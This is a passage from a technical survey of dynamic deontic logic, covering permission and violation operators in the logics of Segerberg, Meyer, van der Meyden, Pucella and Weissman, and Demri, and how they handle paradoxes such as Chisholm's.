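The argument assumes only free choice and the principle that terms for the same action are interchangeable. Anyone who keeps free choice must therefore either give up this principle or deny that P(fire) is what people mean when they permit someone to fire a gun.

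Dignum and colleagues deny that people who permit an action mean to permit every combination that includes it. On their view, a prohibition does cover every combination, so "do not open the window" also rules out opening it while turning off the heater. But permission to open the window covers only that, and not turning on the heater as well. They therefore introduce an operator "only", where only(a) denotes the single event in which a occurs and no other primitive action does. In the running example, only(drive) is driving without drinking. They translate permission to fire a gun as P(only(fire)). This still implies that one may fire only, and aim at the president as well, but that combination is impossible, so the permission is empty.

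In this semantics, only(drive ⊔ drink) contains driving only, drinking only and doing both, so permitting it would permit drunk driving. To offer a choice without the combination, one has to write only(drive) ⊔ only(drink). The content of a permission also depends on the modeller's list of primitive actions. If the modeller adds listening to the radio, permission to drive and do nothing else no longer covers driving with the radio on. *Free choice and contextually permitted actions* (Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa, 1996) combines "only" with a contextual interpretation of action terms, which restricts the settings in which an action can occur, and keeps weak permission alongside the strong kind. The permission-giver then has to describe the relevant settings, which free choice was supposed to make unnecessary.

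A later reply gives up replacement. In 2005 the linguist Mandy Simons proposed that "or" introduces a set of alternatives, and logicians have since applied the idea to actions. "Go by bus or go by train" then denotes a set of two actions, going by bus and going by train. A single action is permitted if at least one way of doing it is legal, and a set is permitted if every action in it is. So permission to go by bus or by train gives permission for each. Permission to fire a gun does not give permission to fire it at the president, because "fire" denotes a single action and "fire at the president or fire elsewhere" denotes a set of two, even though the same events are instances of both.

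In the running example, "you may drive or drink" becomes true because there is a legal way to drive and a legal way to drink. This agrees with ordinary speech, but the person given the permission can no longer assume that every way of using it is legal. A logic of this kind also needs two notions of sameness for actions, having the same instances and offering the same choices. Only actions that offer the same choices can replace each other after "permitted".

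### One situation and one step

Segerberg's logic describes a single situation. Its formulas compare actions and state which are permitted and forbidden, but it has no propositions about the world, so it cannot express that driving is forbidden if the road is closed. It also has no formulas for the effects of an action. In the example, *start* and *bar* are different worlds, and a norm against driving home from the bar would require a different set of legal outcomes in each. Castro and Kulicki also note that the logic has no operator for doing one action after another. Kulicki and Trypuz call such systems one-step logics, because their norms apply only to the actions available in the present situation.

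In 2025, Areces and colleagues rebuilt Segerberg's logic in a form that is easier to extend. Segerberg's algebraic models have one Boolean algebra, of actions, in which the permitted and the forbidden actions are two ideals. Areces and colleagues add a second Boolean algebra, for the meanings of formulas, and treat P and F as functions from actions to those meanings. The axiom for permission becomes an equation, under which P maps the choice between α and β to the conjunction of P(α) and P(β). If the algebra of formulas contains only "true" and "false", the actions that P maps to "true" are Segerberg's ideal of permitted actions. If its elements are sets of worlds, P(α) can be the set of worlds in which α is permitted.

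Each algebra can then change independently of the other. Areces and colleagues recover several logics of Segerberg's family by adding or removing conditions on the algebras, and prove completeness for four new ones. One of these adds propositions about states to the algebra of formulas, so a norm can depend on present facts, such as whether the road is closed. This logic still does not connect an action with the world the action leads to.

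The other three replace one or both of the Boolean algebras with Heyting algebras, the algebras of intuitionistic logic, in which an element and its complement need not add up to the whole. If the formulas form a Heyting algebra, "α is permitted or α is not permitted" is no longer a law, which suits a setting where a permission counts as true only once someone has established it. If the actions form one, −α is the most general action that excludes α, and some behaviour may fall under neither α nor −α. For example, if α is walking, a gait on the border between walking and running may fall under neither. Permission to walk and permission to do whatever excludes walking then do not together imply permission to do every action.

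## Meyer's reduction to the logic of programs, 1988

In 1988 the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer proposed PDeL, a logic that applies norms to actions, as Segerberg's does, but defines them with Anderson's violation constant V. PDeL is a version of dynamic logic, so V is true or false in each world, and the status of an action depends on V in the worlds where the action ends. As Meyer explains in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), a retrospective on this work, one aim was to avoid the unwanted theorems of Anderson's reduction. Another was to make it explicit that the norms concern actions, which von Wright and Anderson had left unclear. The definitions are short:

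- F(α) is [α]V: every way of doing α ends in a violation.
- Pw(α) is ¬F(α), or equivalently ⟨α⟩¬V: some way of doing α ends without one. Meyer writes P for this operator.
- O(α) is F(−α), that is, [−α]V: every way of doing something else ends in a violation.

In the drive-and-drink example, V has the same truth value after sober and drunk driving as long as both lead to *home*. The modeller has to split *home* into a world reached sober and a world reached drunk, and make V true only in the second. Then F(drive ⊓ drink), Pw(drive) and Pw(drink) are all true in *start*, as the norm requires.

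However, PDeL can express much that Segerberg's one-step logic cannot. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum's *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* describes a library where borrowing a book creates an obligation to return it within three weeks. This rule has the form [borrow]O(return), in which an obligation holds after an action. A borrower who fails to return the book must pay two dollars, a rule of the form V → O(pay), in which a violation creates a new obligation.

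### Laws for choice, joint action and sequence

Since the deontic operators abbreviate formulae of dynamic logic, their laws follow from those of the box. By the law for choice given earlier, [α ⊔ β]V is equivalent to [α]V ∧ [β]V, so a choice is forbidden exactly when both options are. Every way of doing α ⊓ β is a way of doing α, so [α]V implies [α ⊓ β]V, and a forbidden action stays forbidden when combined with another. In dynamic logic, [α;β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ, where α;β is α followed by β. With V for φ, this makes F(α;β) equivalent to [α]F(β).

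The laws for weak permission follow by negation, and those for obligation by replacing each action with its complement.

| | Choice, α ⊔ β | Joint action, α ⊓ β | Sequence, α;β |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | equivalent to F(α) ∧ F(β) | follows from F(α) ∨ F(β) | equivalent to [α]F(β) |
| Pw | equivalent to Pw(α) ∨ Pw(β) | implies Pw(α) ∧ Pw(β) | equivalent to ⟨α⟩Pw(β) |
| O | follows from O(α) ∨ O(β) | equivalent to O(α) ∧ O(β) | equivalent to O(α) ∧ [α]O(β) |

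The table includes Ross's paradox, the inference from an obligation to post a letter to an obligation to post it or burn it.

1. O(post) is F(−post).
2. By the law for joint action, F(−post ⊓ −burn).
3. Doing neither is the complement of the choice, so −post ⊓ −burn is −(post ⊔ burn).
4. Therefore O(post ⊔ burn).

In PDeL the conclusion means only that someone who neither posts nor burns the letter ends in a violation, though it sounds like permission to burn it. Burning the letter without posting it is a way of not posting it, so the premise still forbids it. Meyer and colleagues therefore consider the paradox harmless, a mismatch between the formula and its reading in ordinary language. They say the same of the inference from Pw(post) to Pw(post ⊔ burn), where the agent may not be free to choose between the two actions. Leaving the choice to the agent requires strong permission, [α]¬V,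 which has the difficulties with joint actions described earlier.

### Negating a sequence

The law for O(α;β) depends on what counts as not doing a sequence of actions. Someone who was supposed to post a letter and then phone can fail by not posting it, or by posting it and then not phoning. Meyer therefore wanted −(α;β) to be the same action as −α ⊔ (α;−β). Then O(α;β) is equivalent to F(−α) ∧ F(α;−β), and so to O(α) ∧ [α]O(β).

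If actions are relations between worlds, the complement does not behave this way, because a relation contains only the worlds where an action starts and ends, not what happens in between. If sending two text messages happens to produce the same final world as posting and then phoning, the complement of "post, then phone" excludes the pair of worlds that the messages connect, although the person posted nothing. Even for a single step, Meyer wanted "something other than a" to include a different action with the same effect as a.

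So Meyer interprets actions by what people do, not by where they end up. A step is a non-empty set of primitive actions performed together, like the three events of the running example. A trace is an infinite sequence of steps, and an action denotes a set of traces:

- A primitive action a denotes every trace whose first step contains a, whatever comes later.
- Choice is union and joint action is intersection.
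- The complement of α contains all the traces that are not in α.

All traces are infinite, so it no longer matters that failing to post and then phone can take one step or two. The traces outside "post, then phone" are those whose first step lacks posting and those whose first step contains posting but whose second lacks phoning. These are exactly the traces of −post ⊔ (post;−phone).

But infinite traces have no end at which to check whether V is true. Meyer solves this with "significant" prefixes. A prefix of a trace in α is significant if every continuation of it is still in α and no shorter prefix has this property. By the end of the significant prefix, the agent has done α, whatever happens next. For "post" it is the first step, and for "post, then phone" the first two. For the complement of "post, then phone", it is one step if the person does not post and two if the person posts and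 then does not phone. The formula [α]φ is true in a world if φ is true in every world that a significant prefix of α leads to. Meyer also uses significant prefixes to define sequences. Nothing can come after an infinite trace, so the second action starts where the significant prefix of the first one stops.

Under this solution, some of the laws in the table no longer hold in general in PDeL. The choice a ⊔ −a contains every trace, so nothing has to happen for the agent to have done it. Its significant prefix is empty, and [a ⊔ −a]φ means that φ is true now. Meyer gives the example of a clock that advances by one unit whether or not one does a. The clock shows a later time after a and after −a, but not now. The law [α ⊔ β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ therefore holds only if α and β meet certain conditions on their significant prefixes, and some of the laws built on it also need such conditions. Because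 of these complications, much later work allows only complements of primitive actions.

### Three versions of the Chisholm set

A harder test for a deontic logic is a norm that says what to do once another norm has been broken. The best-known example is by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, from 1963:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming.
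3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With p for "he goes" and q for "he tells them", the natural translations into standard deontic logic are O(p), O(p → q), ¬p → O(¬q) and ¬p. The first two imply O(q) and the last two imply O(¬q), which contradict each other in that logic. Other translations avoid the contradiction but make a sentence redundant. For example, if the second sentence is translated as p → O(q), it follows from ¬p, and if the third is translated as O(¬p → ¬q), it follows from O(p).

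PDeL can express the order of actions, and Meyer and colleagues distinguish three versions of the set according to whether the second duty comes after, during or before the first. In all three, the fourth sentence has no translation, because [α]φ means that φ would be true after α, not that anyone does α.

In the forward version, the second duty comes after the first. Suppose the man ought to go and then report his visit, and ought not to report one if he stays at home. The norms are O(go), [go]O(report) and [−go]O(−report). By the law for sequences, the first two give O(go;report). The first and third give [−go](V ∧ F(report)), so if he stays at home he has broken a norm and must still not report a visit. The norms are consistent because the duty to report and the duty not to report hold in different worlds.

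The parallel version has the same form as a puzzle that James Forrester published in 1984. Murder is forbidden, but someone who commits murder ought to do it gently. If the second norm is F(murder ⊓ −gentle), it follows from F(murder) by the law for joint action and adds nothing. With only one constant, V, no violation can be worse than another, since V is true after each. Meyer therefore gave each norm its own constant, V₁, V₂ and so on, and defined Fᵢ(α) as [α]Vᵢ and Oᵢ(α) as [−α]Vᵢ. The norms become F₁(murder) and F₂(murder ⊓ −gentle), and neither implies the other. A gentle murderer incurs V₁, and a brutal one incurs both V₁ and V₂. The parallel Chisholm set likewise becomes O₁(α), F₂(α ⊓ −β) and F₃(−α ⊓ β).

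Chisholm's own example is the backward version, since the man has to tell his neighbours before he goes. Meyer and colleagues write it as O₁(go), F₂(−tell;go) and F₃(tell;−go), and admit that a translation closer to the English would need an operator for reasoning backwards. The first formula also has a problem of timing. O₁(go) is [−go]V₁, so it requires the man to go in the very next step. If he spends that step telling his neighbours, he incurs V₁, although he is doing exactly what he should. The duty to go has to apply to the second step, whatever he does in the first, which is [tell]O₁(go) ∧ [−tell]O₁(go). The three norms then have these consequences:

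| First step | Second step | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| tells them | goes | none |
| tells them | does not go | V₁ and V₃ |
| does not tell them | goes | V₂ |
| does not tell them | does not go | V₁ |

Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, gives a similar ranking, in which announcing a visit and staying at home is worst. He assumes that two violations are worse than one, but warns against also assuming that breaking the original duty is always worse than breaking a duty that applies after the first breach. For example, a man who fails to help his neighbours still ought not to shoot them, and shooting them would be the worse offence.

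Norms of this kind are common outside philosophy. Meyer and colleagues examine overseas trade, where sellers are reluctant to ship goods before being paid and buyers are reluctant to pay before receiving them. The parties therefore use a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership of the goods and that the carrier gives the seller in exchange for them. One norm, which concerns states, is that if the carrier has the goods, the seller ought to have the bill. In Anderson's form, V₁ is true in every world where the carrier has the goods and the seller lacks the bill. If the seller hands over the goods and the carrier does not issue the bill, the result is such a world, so F₁(hand over ⊓ −issue) follows. A corresponding norm protects the carrier, and the contract obliges the seller to hand over the goods. These three norms form a parallel Chisholm set.

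Later the seller has to send the bill to a bank to be paid. But under another norm, the bank ought to have the bill only if the seller has the money. Sending the bill is therefore obligatory under one norm and, until the bank pays, forbidden under another. With a single constant, V would be true whether or not the seller sent the bill, so the specification could not distinguish a seller halfway through a transaction from one who has defaulted. Separate constants show which norm was violated.

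### The president objection

In 1990 and again in 1996, Ron van der Meyden objected to the law for permitted sequences. Half of it is ⟨α⟩Pw(β) → Pw(α;β), which means that if there is a way of doing α after which β is permitted, then α followed by β is permitted. The law therefore implies that if there is a way of shooting the president after which one may remain silent, it is permitted to shoot the president and then remain silent.

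The proof takes one line, because Pw(α;β) is ⟨α;β⟩¬V, which is ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩¬V, which is ⟨α⟩Pw(β). It does not use the complement, joint action or choice. For this reason, Anglberger considers the result the more serious of the two main objections to PDeL in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, and concludes that the definition of F has to be given up. Meyer accepts the point and summarises it with the proverb that the end justifies the means. In PDeL, only a violation in the last world matters, so a sequence with a murder in the middle counts as permitted if V is false by the end.

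A defender can require that V never become false again once it is true. This is the "no pardon" principle, V → [β]V for every β, which Meyer adopted in a 1987 paper. If shooting the president leads to V, nothing is permitted afterwards, and the sequence is forbidden. However, this reply has its own drawback.

### Anglberger's paradox and Meyer's reply

Albert Anglberger's *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes* (2008) derives F(α) → [α]F(β) in PDeL, which means that after a forbidden action, every action is forbidden. Meyer had found a similar argument in 1989 that proves the theorem in a few steps for primitive actions a and b.

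1. Every trace of a;b is also a trace of a, so a is the same action as a ⊔ (a;b).
2. If F(a), then F(a ⊔ (a;b)), and by the law for choice F(a;b).
3. F(a;b) is equivalent to [a]F(b).

Since b can be any action, it can be γ ⊔ −γ, the complement of the impossible action γ ⊓ −γ. Forbidding this complement makes the impossible action obligatory, so after any forbidden action one is obliged to perform an impossible one. If one adds the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which standard deontic logic has but PDeL lacks, it also follows that no possible action is forbidden. An impossible action is never weakly permitted, so under this principle no world can contain an obligation to perform one. Every outcome of a forbidden action would contain such an obligation, so a forbidden action can have no outcome.

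The theorem also undermines the solution of the forward Chisholm set. The first norm, O(go), is F(−go), which by the theorem implies [−go]F(report), and this is the third norm, [−go]O(−report). By the same argument, O(go) also implies [−go]O(report). The first norm alone therefore makes both reporting and not reporting obligatory for a man who stays at home, so the logic gives him no guidance.

Meyer replied in 2019 that Anglberger had left out significant prefixes. Suppose that keeping a book past its due date leads to a violation, and that returning it with a fine clears the violation. Then F(keep) is true and F(keep;return) is false, because V is checked after one step in the first case and after two in the second. Whether a violation lasts depends on what happens next, and the algebra of traces alone does not determine this.

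Meyer's semantics does block the derivation, but the step that fails is the law for choice. The agent has done a ⊔ (a;b) as soon as the first step contains a, so forbidding the choice doesn't constrain what is true a step later. Meyer instead blames the naive replacement of one action term by another that denotes the same traces. Replacing a with a ⊔ (a;b) is harmless, because significant prefixes depend only on the set of traces, so the two terms have the same ones.

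The reply saves the 1988 semantics but gives up the simple axioms that made the reduction attractive. Meyer and colleagues themselves list the laws for choice and joint action without restrictions, and anyone who combines this list with the algebra of traces can derive the paradox. The reply also assumes that violations can end. Under the no-pardon principle, which rules this out, Anglberger's theorem follows without any algebra: if α leads to V, and V persists through β, then β is forbidden after α.

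The equivalence of F(α;β) and [α]F(β) in PDeL connects the two objections. For any forbidden α and any β, either β is forbidden after every way of doing α or the sequence α;β is permitted. If violations last, the first is true of every β, which is Anglberger's result. If some β clears the violation, the second is true of that β, as in the case of the president. Neither consequence is acceptable for murder followed by silence if "forbidden" means that the agent does something wrong in that step.

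With several constants, one can accept the first possibility for only some norms. V₁ can stay true forever after the murder, while V₂ is true only after further offences. Every action after the murder is then forbidden in the sense of F₁, but F₂ still distinguishes between actions. Pasotti objects that each constant obeys the laws of the original V, so PDeL with n constants has every paradox n times. The paradoxical theorems do hold for each constant, but they do less harm when the operator for another constant still distinguishes between actions. The reader has to understand F₁(β) as "β leaves the murder on record", which is not what people usually mean by "forbidden".

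### Tracking changes of status

Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa took up this last difficulty in 1994. In PDeL, someone with an overdue library book is forbidden to read a newspaper, because the book is still overdue afterwards. They replaced the single test at the end with a comparison of the worlds before and after the action:

- F⁻(α) is ¬V ∧ [α]V. The action creates a violation.
- P~(α) is ¬V ∧ [α]¬V. There is no violation before or after.
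- F~(α) is V ∧ [α]V. An existing violation remains.
- P⁺(α) is V ∧ [α]¬V. The action clears a violation.

Reading the newspaper now falls under F~, which Meyer calls deontically indifferent, and returning the book falls under P⁺. With one constant for each norm, the operators also distinguish the offences in Chisholm's and Forrester's examples.

The four operators leave some actions without a status, since an action that may or may not lead to a violation falls under none of them. They also do not answer the president objection. If V is false before the murder and false after the silence, the whole sequence falls under P~. The operators do better when applied to each step separately, because the murder then falls under F⁻, but the silence falls under P⁺, as if it had made amends. The operators describe changes in V accurately, but cannot correct a V that becomes false too easily. Van der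 Meyden's solution was to drop the constant V and mark single transitions as permitted or not.

### Other formulae for "forbidden" and "permitted"

Meyer calls an action forbidden if every execution leads to a violation, so driving is not forbidden in the example. One could instead call an action forbidden if some execution leads to a violation, and define F(α) as ⟨α⟩V. Driving is then forbidden, because one can do it drunk. "Not forbidden" becomes [α]¬V, which is strong permission. Segerberg had already defined permission this way in 1980, as [α]OK, where OK is true in normatively satisfactory worlds.

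Jan Broersen's *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics* (2004) uses a similar formula, [α]¬Vₚ, where Vₚ is a violation specific to permission. Broersen defines each deontic operator separately, so prohibition is no longer the negation of permission. As a result, a permitted action remains permitted in combination with any other action. Anglberger grants that this makes sense if "α" always means every way of doing α, but replies that people do not use action words that way in law and ethics.

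Changing "every" to "some" doesn't resolve the example of the president's murder. Strong permission for a sequence, [α;β]¬V, is equivalent to [α][β]¬V, which again evaluates V only in the last world. If V is always false after the murder followed by silence, the sequence is permitted under all of these definitions.

Anglberger's own proposal compares an action with its alternatives. The pilot of a failing aircraft can attempt a crash landing, which may save some passengers, or do nothing, which will kill them all. Both lead to a bad state, so PDeL forbids both, but nobody would blame the pilot for the landing. Anglberger therefore orders the constants by severity, so that V₂ implies V₁, V₃ implies V₂, and so on, just as a sentence of three days in prison includes one of two days. An action α is then forbidden if three conditions are met:

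- α may lead to some violation, ⟨α⟩V₁.
- It is possible to do something other than α.
- For some degree k, α always leads to Vₖ, but something other than α may avoid Vₖ.

Suppose that doing nothing always leads to V₃, and that the landing always leads to V₂ but may avoid V₃. Then doing nothing is forbidden. The landing is not forbidden, because its only alternative, doing nothing, is at least as bad at every degree. Anglberger says that the earlier paradoxes disappear. The president formula is indeed no longer a theorem, because if β is the only action possible after α, β cannot be forbidden there, but α;β can still be forbidden if an alternative to α was better. However, shooting the president and then remaining silent is still permitted if no violation is left after the silence, because the sequence then fails the first condition.

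### What counts as something else

Obligation also depends on the complement, and Broersen's work changes the foundations while keeping the reduction. Boolean modal logic, which allows choice, joint action and the absolute complement inside boxes, can express that a formula is true in every world of the model, because every world is reached by α or by −α. The absolute complement gives an absurd result for obligations. If O(post) is [−post]V and posting does not lead back to the present world, then −post relates the present world to itself, so V is true now and merely having to post a letter is already a violation.

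Broersen takes the complement relative to the largest action that the logic's operations can build from the primitive actions, so "something else" contains only what the agent can do. The result depends on the language. If the operations are choice and joint action, the largest action covers any single step. If the language also has repetition, the largest action includes sequences of any length, and −post contains long sequences too.

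If complements stay within a single step, the logic also has a short complete list of laws. They are the basic laws of the box, the law for choice without Meyer's conditions, the law that [α]φ is true of every impossible α, and a rule that lets equal terms of the Boolean algebra replace each other. The proof that nothing is missing is easy for finitely many primitive actions:

1. Every action is a choice between atoms, so the law for choice turns each formula into one whose boxes contain only atoms.
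2. No law connects the boxes of different atoms, so each behaves like an independent necessity operator of the modal logic K, whose completeness is well known. Every consistent formula therefore has a model with one relation for each atom.
3. In this model two atoms may connect the same pair of worlds, which would put the pair in both α and −α. To prevent this, make a copy of each world for every atom, and let each atom lead only to its own copies. This changes the truth of no formula.

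The drawback is that actions are relations again, so a different action with the same result no longer counts as doing something else. That made driving without drinking empty in the original example. The reduction already requires splitting home into two states, and this split fixes that case.

A better complement does not settle whether a norm concerns the result of an action or the steps leading to it. In the thesis *Modal Action Logics for Reasoning about Reactive Systems* (2003), Broersen calls the first kind goal norms and the second process norms, and Anglberger attributes PDeL's problems to mixing the two. In PDeL, F(α;β) is a goal norm because it depends only on the last world, while O(α;β) is a process norm because the first wrong step already leads to a violation.

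In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck keep a constant for bad states but interpret actions as sequences of states, and they add a modality for the process of an action. A definition can then depend on the intermediate states, such as the one just after the president is shot.

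## Permission attached to transitions, 1990 to 2007

*The dynamic logic of permission* (van der Meyden 1990) replaces the violation constant with a list of the permitted steps. Its dynamic logic of permission (DLP) was intended for legal information systems, which must distinguish the absence of a prohibition from free-choice permission. DLP extends PDL with an operator for each.

A DLP model contains worlds, primitive actions that lead from world to world, and a policy set, which is a set of pairs of worlds. A transition from w to v is permitted, or "green", if the pair (w, v) is in the policy set, and "red" otherwise. A sequence of transitions is green if and only if every transition in it is green. An action therefore denotes a set of executions rather than a set of pairs of start and end worlds, where an execution is the whole sequence of worlds the agent passes through. An execution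 of α;β is an execution of α continued by one of β, an execution of α ⊔ β is an execution of either, and an execution of α* is any finite number of executions of α in a row, possibly zero. The empty execution is green because it contains no red transition.

- Perm(α)φ is true in w if some green execution of α from w ends in a world where φ is true.
- FreePerm(α)φ is true in w if every execution of α from w that ends in a world where φ is true is green.

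These names for the operators come from Pucella and Weissman's *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*. In its example, Alice wants a file that she can download from the network or copy from a disk, but only copying is permitted. Perm(download ⊔ copy)haveFile is true, because copying is a permitted way to get the file, and FreePerm(download ⊔ copy)haveFile is false, because downloading is not permitted. If φ is the formula "true", which holds in every world, Perm(α)φ is weak permission, Pw(α), and FreePerm(α)φ is strong permission, P(α).

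Weakening φ makes Perm(α)φ easier to satisfy, because more green executions qualify, but makes FreePerm(α)φ harder to satisfy, because more executions have to be green. If no execution of α leads to φ, FreePerm(α)φ is vacuously true. If some execution does, FreePerm(α)φ implies Perm(α)φ.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) uses a similar pair of operators. Each agent has a non-empty set of permitted actions in each state. One operator means that some permitted action of the agent leaves φ possible, and the other means that every action of the agent that leaves φ possible is permitted. Permission here applies to an agent's action, not to a transition.

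### Murder followed by silence

The table below gives the laws for the two operators. Each formula is equivalent to the operator applied to the action at the head of its column.

| | Choice, α ⊔ β | Sequence, α;β | Repetition, α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perm | Perm(α)φ ∨ Perm(β)φ | Perm(α)Perm(β)φ | φ ∨ Perm(α;α*)φ |
| FreePerm | FreePerm(α)φ ∧ FreePerm(β)φ | FreePerm(α)⟨β⟩φ ∧ [α]FreePerm(β)φ | FreePerm(α;α*)φ |

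Under the DLP law for Perm and sequences, shooting the president and then remaining silent is not permitted. Suppose that shooting the president leads from *before* to *after*, and remaining silent leads from *after* to *later*. Suppose also that the policy set contains the pair (*after*, *later*) but not (*before*, *after*). Then Perm(silent)true is true in *after*, so ⟨shoot⟩Perm(silent)true is true in *before*. This would make the sequence permitted in PDeL, but the DLP law requires Perm(shoot)Perm(silent)true, which is false in *before* because the policy set contains no execution of "shoot" that starts there.

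DLP also avoids the opposite consequence, that everything is forbidden after a forbidden action. Remaining silent is permitted in *after*, although "shoot, then remain silent" is forbidden in *before*.

A sequence is red if any of its steps is red, however good the later steps are. In the world *before*, murder followed by surrender and murder followed by flight are therefore equally forbidden. Distinguishing them requires stating the norm for the world after the murder, for example as [shoot](Perm(surrender)true ∧ ¬Perm(flee)true).

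DLP has no complement or joint action, so it cannot define obligation as the prohibition of doing something else. Csirmaz points out in *Multi-level permission* that it can still express a weaker kind of obligation, written ¬Perm(α)¬φ in DLP's notation. This formula means that every green execution of α ends with φ true, so anyone who does α and keeps to the rules must bring about φ.

Gabbay, Gammaitoni and Sun (2013), in *The paradoxes of permission*, add a complement and an obligation operator to models of van der Meyden's kind. In their logic, each world has approved sets of next worlds. An action is permitted if every step of every execution leads to a world in a set approved at the world where that step begins. It is obligatory if, in addition, the worlds where it can end form a set approved at the world where the action begins. They leave a complete list of axioms to later work.

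### Worlds that record how one arrived

Van der Meyden's main result is a complete axiom system, in which a formula is provable if and only if it is true in every world of every DLP model. The axioms are those of PDL, the laws in the table, some laws that relate the operators to each other, and principles of induction for repetition. Pucella and Weissman reprint the list with one error, making FreePerm(α)(φ ∨ ψ) equivalent to FreePerm(α)φ ∨ FreePerm(α)ψ. By the definition, it is equivalent to FreePerm(α)φ ∧ FreePerm(α)ψ. For example, if α has just two executions, a green one that leads only to φ and a red one that leads only to ψ, then FreePerm(α)φ is true and FreePerm(α)(φ ∨ ψ) is false.

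The completeness proof requires a model for any formula that the axioms do not refute. Csirmaz, who follows van der Meyden's proof closely, builds this model in four steps, given here for the case in which each transition is either green or red.

1. Collect the formula's parts, together with the formulas into which the laws break them up. This is a finite set.
2. Let a world be a pair that consists of a maximal consistent selection from this set and a colour, green or red.
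3. Let every transition that arrives at a green world be green, and every transition that arrives at a red world be red. The transitions that leave a world depend only on its selection, not on its colour.
4. Show, by induction on the structure of actions, that a formula in the set is true in exactly the worlds whose selection contains it.

Because of the third step, each world in this model records the status of the transition that led to it. In the drive-and-drink example, *home* must be split as in PDeL, because a policy set cannot contain the pair (*start*, *home*) for sober driving and omit it for drunk driving.

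Other models separate the two journeys differently. In van der Meyden's original models, as Gabbay and colleagues describe them, a primitive action may denote sequences of several transitions, so the drunk journey could pass through an intermediate world that the sober one avoids. In Csirmaz's models, each transition has its own status, and a green and a red transition may connect the same two worlds. These differences matter when modelling a particular system, but they don't affect the theorems, because every satisfiable formula also has a model of the split kind.

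Csirmaz replaces green and red with any finite number of levels, which represent degrees of confidence that a step is appropriate. A sequence has the level of its weakest step, and free-choice permission at level p means that no execution at or below p leads to φ. One of Csirmaz's axioms implies that a sequence is at or below p only if one of its parts is. This holds if all levels are comparable, as green and red are. But Csirmaz also allows incomparable levels, and the axiom fails for these because a sequence with one step at each of two incomparable levels ranks below both.

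### Granting and revoking permissions

A DLP formula concerns one fixed policy set. In 2004 Pucella and Weissman added two operators so that they could compare policies and examine a change before anyone adopts it. In both, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are formulas without modal or deontic operators.

- Grant(ρ₁, ρ₂)φ means that φ is true once every transition from a ρ₁-world to a ρ₂-world has been added to the policy set.
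- Revoke(ρ₁, ρ₂)φ means that φ is true once all these transitions have been removed from it.

In their main example, Alice has a junior library card and asks for an adult card, because she wants to read the books on classical philosophy in the adult section. The librarian, Libby, is willing, unless the card would also admit Alice to the erotic literature. Let "adult" be true in exactly the worlds at which one arrives by an action that requires an adult card. Libby can then check each action α with the formula

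¬Perm(α)true ∧ Grant(true, adult)Perm(α)true.

If the formula is true in some world of the library's model, the new card would permit α in that world and the old card does not. The example assumes that each world records how it was reached. If some transitions into a world require an adult card and others do not, the modeller must first split that world.

An update can also occur in the middle of a formula. Suppose a university forbids students to defend a thesis before they have met their minor requirements, then replaces this rule with one that makes them meet the requirements before they pass the preliminary exam. Under either rule alone, nobody can defend without meeting the requirements. But a student who passes the exam under the old rule and defends under the new one never has to meet them. The formula Perm(exam)Grant(passed, defended)Perm(defend)true, evaluated where a student has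 not met the requirements, expresses this loophole because the update comes after the exam.

Another application is the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which users should have only the permissions their work requires. Pucella and Weissman distinguish two readings of the principle: either no transition can be removed from the policy set without preventing someone's work, or no smaller policy set would be enough for the work. If a user can reach a file in one step or by a detour of two steps, and only the detour is permitted, the policy set satisfies the first reading but not the second. Pucella and Weissman's formulas for such tests grant the listed transitions one by one, which adds them to whatever was already permitted. To test exactly the listed set, the formula must begin with Revoke(true, true), which empties the policy set.

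The operators change the status of only single transitions. If every transition from a world where Alice is at school to a world where she is at home becomes permitted, she may cycle home or take a cab. It does not follow that she may cycle to the docks, get someone to buy her beer, and then go home.

Pucella and Weissman give a complete axiom system for the extended logic. Neither operator affects primitive propositions, and both can move past "not", "and" and the diamond, since a change of policy does not change what is possible. The characteristic axiom for Grant is

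Grant(ρ₁, ρ₂)(ρ₁ ∧ ⟨a⟩ρ₂) → Grant(ρ₁, ρ₂)Perm(a)ρ₂,

for primitive actions a. If one is in a ρ₁-world and a can lead to a ρ₂-world, then after the grant it may. This is false in van der Meyden's original models. Suppose that the primitive action d leads from s₁ through s₂ to s₃, and that the grant covers only the transition from s₁ to s₃. Then d can lead to s₃, but neither of its two steps is green. Pucella and Weissman therefore require each primitive action to be a single transition.

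The order of updates matters. A grant followed by a revocation has the same effect as the revocation followed by a grant of only those transitions that the revocation would not have removed. The axiom expresses this smaller grant as two grants, one for transitions that start outside the revocation's starting worlds and one for transitions that end outside its destination worlds.

### Translating permission into PDL

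*A Reduction from DLP to PDL* (Demri 2005) translates a logic stronger than Pucella and Weissman's into PDL. The translation moves the policy set into the names of the actions by replacing each primitive action a with two, a⁺ for its green steps and a⁻ for its red ones.

Three programs then correspond to each action α. The program all(α) contains every execution, and one obtains it by replacing each primitive a in α with a⁺ ⊔ a⁻. The program green(α) contains only the green executions, and one obtains it by replacing a with a⁺. The program red(α) contains the executions with at least one red step. It needs a definition by induction, which follows Csirmaz's axioms for executions of low confidence:

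- red(a) is a⁻.
- red(α ⊔ β) is red(α) ⊔ red(β).
- red(α;β) is (red(α);all(β)) ⊔ (all(α);red(β)), since the red step may be in either part.
- red(α*) is all(α)*;red(α);all(α)*, since some round must contain a red step, and the rounds before and after it may be of any kind.

With φ′ for the translation of φ, the translation replaces

- ⟨α⟩φ with ⟨all(α)⟩φ′,
- Perm(α)φ with ⟨green(α)⟩φ′, and
- FreePerm(α)φ with ¬⟨red(α)⟩φ′, which means that no execution with a red step leads to φ′.

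For the president, Perm(shoot;silent)true becomes ⟨shoot⁺;silent⁺⟩true. This is false in *before*, which has a shoot⁻ step but no shoot⁺ step. For Alice, FreePerm(download ⊔ copy)haveFile becomes ¬⟨download⁻ ⊔ copy⁻⟩haveFile, which is false because a download⁻ step leads to a state where haveFile is true.

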